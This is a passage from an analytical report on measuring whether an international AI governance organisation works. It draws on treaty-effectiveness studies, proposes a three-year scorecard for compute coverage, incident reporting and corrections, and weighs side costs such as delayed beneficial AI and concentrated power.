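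An AI organisation could help later researchers judge whether joining changed a state's rules by recording what each state requires of its developers before negotiations begin, and again on the day it signs. If researchers had only the record from signing, a state that introduced testing in order to join would seem not to have changed. The earlier record would reveal that change, but on its own it would also make a state that would have introduced testing anyway look like a success. Developers' records of decisions could help to tell these two cases apart, for example by showing that a company delayed a release because of the coming rule.

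A change of government is another test, because the new leaders did not choose the commitment. Warren and his co-authors found that changes in a government's political orientation, in either direction, affect compliance with the same IMF article. If an American president signed an AI agreement and a successor who disliked it still complied, that would be much better evidence that the agreement constrains the country than several years of compliance by the president who signed it.

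### What a review of 224 evaluations found

The broadest evidence on treaties is a 2022 review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Its lead author, Steven Hoffman, says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. His co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

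The team sorted the treaties into six policy fields and recorded whether each had procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency or enforcement. Enforcement meant that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and migration, the team converted every result into a *Z-statistic*, an estimated effect divided by its standard error.

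Poirier and Hoffman's review, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, with or without enforcement procedures. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect overall. In those five fields, enforcement was the only one of the four procedures it examined that was associated with better results. This is a concern for an AI organisation that would begin with audits and published reports, which are forms of oversight and transparency. But the review did not separate prisoner's dilemmas from stag hunts, in which information is more useful.

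The review's averages combine very different things. Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) said in their protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that they were willing to pool a broad range of populations, treaties and outcomes, and then look for reasons why the results differed. They had planned to measure the size of each effect, whereas a Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero. A small effect can therefore have a higher Z-statistic than a large one if researchers measured it more precisely. For example, an effect of 2 points with a standard error of 0.5 has a Z-statistic of 4, while an effect of 10 points with a standard error of 5 has a Z-statistic of 2.

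The review also included few studies of security treaties, which are the closest parallel to a limit on frontier AI. Finding no significant effect in a small group of studies is weak evidence that such treaties fail. Researchers struggle to evaluate a treaty that nearly every state has joined, like the Montreal Protocol, because almost no outsiders are left to compare with its members.

The finding on enforcement has its own selection problem, because governments decide which treaties get penalties and whether to join them. Spilker (2012) raises this objection to research on trade agreements that can withdraw economic benefits over human rights abuses. Suppose all ten members of a treaty with sanctions already meant to comply, but only 20 of the 50 members of a similar treaty without sanctions did. Compliance would be 100 per cent under the first treaty and 40 per cent under the second, even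 if the sanctions had not changed any state's conduct. The bias could also run the other way if governments reserve sanctions for the hardest problems. The review is still a reason to include penalties in an AI agreement, but the founders can't use it to estimate how much difference penalties would make.

A later study of the tobacco treaty was more favourable than Hoffman and Poirier's. *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, published in Nature Medicine in 2024, tracked the share of people who smoke in 170 countries, excluding China, from the year each ratified. It associated the treaty with 24 million fewer young smokers and 2 million more people who had quit over a decade. The two studies measured different things, and a country can have fewer smokers who each smoke more. Smoking also fell faster where governments raised tobacco taxes by at least 10 percentage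 points around the time they ratified. This could mean either that the treaty encouraged the taxes or that governments determined to reduce smoking did both.

Results also vary for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, the treaty with the worst record in the review. Poirier and Hoffman associate it with more child labour and no improvement in health. But *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* cites earlier work by Simmons that found a small, weakly significant rise in measles vaccination after countries ratified it. Because results disagree in this way, the review's overall pattern is more useful than its finding on any one treaty.

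### How far the evidence applies to AI

An AI agreement may take effect too slowly to be useful. *Measuring the performance of Antarctic Treaty decision‐making* reports that some measures under the treaty took up to 21 years to enter into force, and one took 30. An AI standard that took even two years could be useless by the time it applied. More encouragingly, studies in the review found the largest effects when states signed a treaty, smaller ones when they ratified it, and none when it took legal force. Poirier suggests that the attention and contact between governments during negotiations may matter more than the law itself. If so, an AI agreement could start to work before parliaments approve it. But the IMF case suggests another possible explanation, that states sign just after changing their behaviour for other reasons.

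An AI agreement would have a less direct effect than most trade and finance treaties, which mainly govern what states do themselves, such as setting tariffs. It would work only if governments also controlled private developers. Hoffman and Poirier warn in their tobacco study that strict rules in one country can encourage companies to move to places with fewer rules. Such moves may have contributed to the rise in smoking outside rich countries, although the study's data cannot prove it. AI companies could move in the same way. The results of an AI agreement may still be easier to measure than those of a child labour agreement, because a few large developers are easier to watch than millions of employers and keep detailed records of computing and releases.

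The spread of AI models is a clearer disadvantage for regulators. If nine-tenths of smokers live under good tobacco laws, most smokers benefit whatever happens elsewhere, but a dangerous model that anyone can download may harm people in every country. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes a similar problem among companies that make DNA to order: a single unregulated supplier can become a safe haven for customers whom others would refuse. Because algorithms keep improving, an agreement can often only delay the spread of a capability. The organisation should measure that delay and check whether hospitals, banks and laboratories have used the time to improve their defences.

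The small number of frontier states helps most. The review found that treaties from smaller negotiating groups tended to have larger effects, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries. The United States and China could negotiate the central limits in a group of that size. However, Poirier also suggests that small groups may do better because their members already think alike, and these two do not. A small group also makes the agreement harder to evaluate, since researchers cannot compare two members with a similar pair that did not sign.

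The organisation can get better evidence by experimenting with its own procedures. It could choose 100 of 200 medium-sized data centres at random for extra inspections, then run the same surprise check at all 200. Because the choice was random, a clear difference between the two groups would be due to the extra inspections. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* reports that the one randomised trial of workplace enforcement, in Ontario, found no significant effect. Other studies found that enforcement reduced the odds of an accident by 7 to 23 per cent, depending on how long they followed the workplaces. An AI trial might need many sites to detect an effect that small. There are too few frontier laboratories to compare in this way, so the organisation could only vary the timing of its checks there.

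### A scorecard for the first three years

Five measures could give members an early indication of progress. The goals in the table are illustrative.

| Measure | Goal after three years | How it could improve while safety does not |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frontier compute that inspectors can check | 80 per cent | Members redefine military sites as outside the total |
| Median time from a credible report of a new risk to a revised standard in force | 60 days | Drafters make trivial revisions or record risks late |
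| Share of serious findings that states correct on time | 90 per cent | Auditors accept new paperwork as a correction |
| Share of known undeclared activity that others found before inspectors did | Below 20 per cent | Outsiders stop looking, or cheats hide better |
| Incidents reported | A rise at first, with developers reporting at least 90 per cent of known serious incidents themselves | Developers report trivial faults and hide serious ones |

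Coverage is a better measure than the number of members. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* weights membership of environmental treaties by national income, which gives the Convention on Biological Diversity only 0.714 out of 1 because the United States is not a party. For AI, compute is a more relevant weight than income, but coverage then depends on which sites are included in the total. If inspectors can check 80 of the world's 100 units of frontier compute and the other 20 are at military sites, excluding those sites raises coverage from 80 to 100 per cent without any new inspections. The organisation should keep exempt and suspected sites in the total, even if it can only estimate their size.

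The time it takes to revise a standard can look short if staff count only finished revisions. Suppose two risks led to revised standards after 30 and 50 days, while three others have waited 300 days without a revision. The average for the finished revisions is 40 days, but the median for all five risks is at least 300. Staff should measure the time from when an outsider or a member first reports the risk, so that they cannot improve the figure by taking longer to acknowledge the risk.

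The organisation should take a similar precaution with correction rates. If a state corrects 90 clerical errors and ignores ten serious deficiencies, it has corrected 90 per cent of its findings. The organisation should report the rate for each grade of finding separately and revisit some corrected cases without notice.

Comparing the undeclared sites that inspectors find with those that others find can help to estimate how many both have missed. Suppose inspectors find 12 sites, and journalists, whistleblowers and intelligence services find ten, six of which the inspectors also found. If inspectors have found the same share of all undeclared sites as of the outsiders' sites, 60%, the total is 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20. The two groups have found 16 between them, so four remain hidden. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It works only if the two groups search independently. In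 practice, both will tend to find the most visible sites, so the true number of hidden sites is probably higher.

Incident reports are the hardest measure to interpret. If reports rise from 40 to 80 a year while the true number of incidents stays at 200, the share reported has risen from 20 to 40 per cent. If the true number has doubled to 400, the share is still 20 per cent and there is twice as much harm. To tell which has happened, the staff could compare developers' reports with insurance claims, news coverage and victims' accounts. They should also publish how long each report took to arrive, given the delay in the Australian case.

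Someone other than the secretariat should calculate the scores, because the secretariat's budget may depend on them. The evaluators should publish their definitions before the first year's data arrive, as Hoffman's team did by registering its protocol in advance. Otherwise members will be tempted to choose whichever definition makes the organisation look best.

### The costs of success

An agreement can achieve its own aims and do damage elsewhere. Trade agreements have the best record in the 2022 review, but *US and EU Free Trade Agreements and implementation of policies* finds that countries with American trade agreements were 37 per cent less likely to require graphic health warnings in full. Other differences between these countries might explain the gap, but a review that measured only trade would not have detected it. The AI organisation should publish the harm it is likely to cause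 in other areas alongside the scorecard.

The most obvious harm the regime can do is to delay beneficial uses of AI. Suppose a medical AI system would save 1,000 lives a month, and testing delays it by two months. In that time, 2,000 people die whom the system would have saved. The delay is still worthwhile if the tests reduce the chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people by one in 1,000, because that saves 10,000 lives on average. A reduction of one in 10,000 would save only 1,000, so the delay would do more harm than good. Nobody knows these probabilities well, but the organisation can record how long harmless systems wait and which tests almost never find a fault. It could also allow supervised use in a few hospitals while testing continues.

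Successful rules could also concentrate power. If only three companies may run the most capable systems, fewer people can misuse them, but those companies and their governments gain influence over everyone who depends on them. The scorecard would not show this, because three companies are easier to inspect than 30 and coverage would probably rise. Evaluators could track how many new developers gain approval, how long approval takes, and whether customers in smaller states can change suppliers. The organisation would also hold a valuable list of the world's largest data centres and their weaknesses, so its members should limit who can see it and for what purpose.

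False assurance could cancel out the benefit. Suppose the rules halve the number of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, but hospitals feel safer and spend less on security, so each attack is three times as likely to succeed. Successful attacks would then rise by half. Governments can also use membership as cover. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that some repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. To make this harder, each AI certificate could state what inspectors were unable to check, and members could keep testing their hospitals' defences as if no other state were complying.
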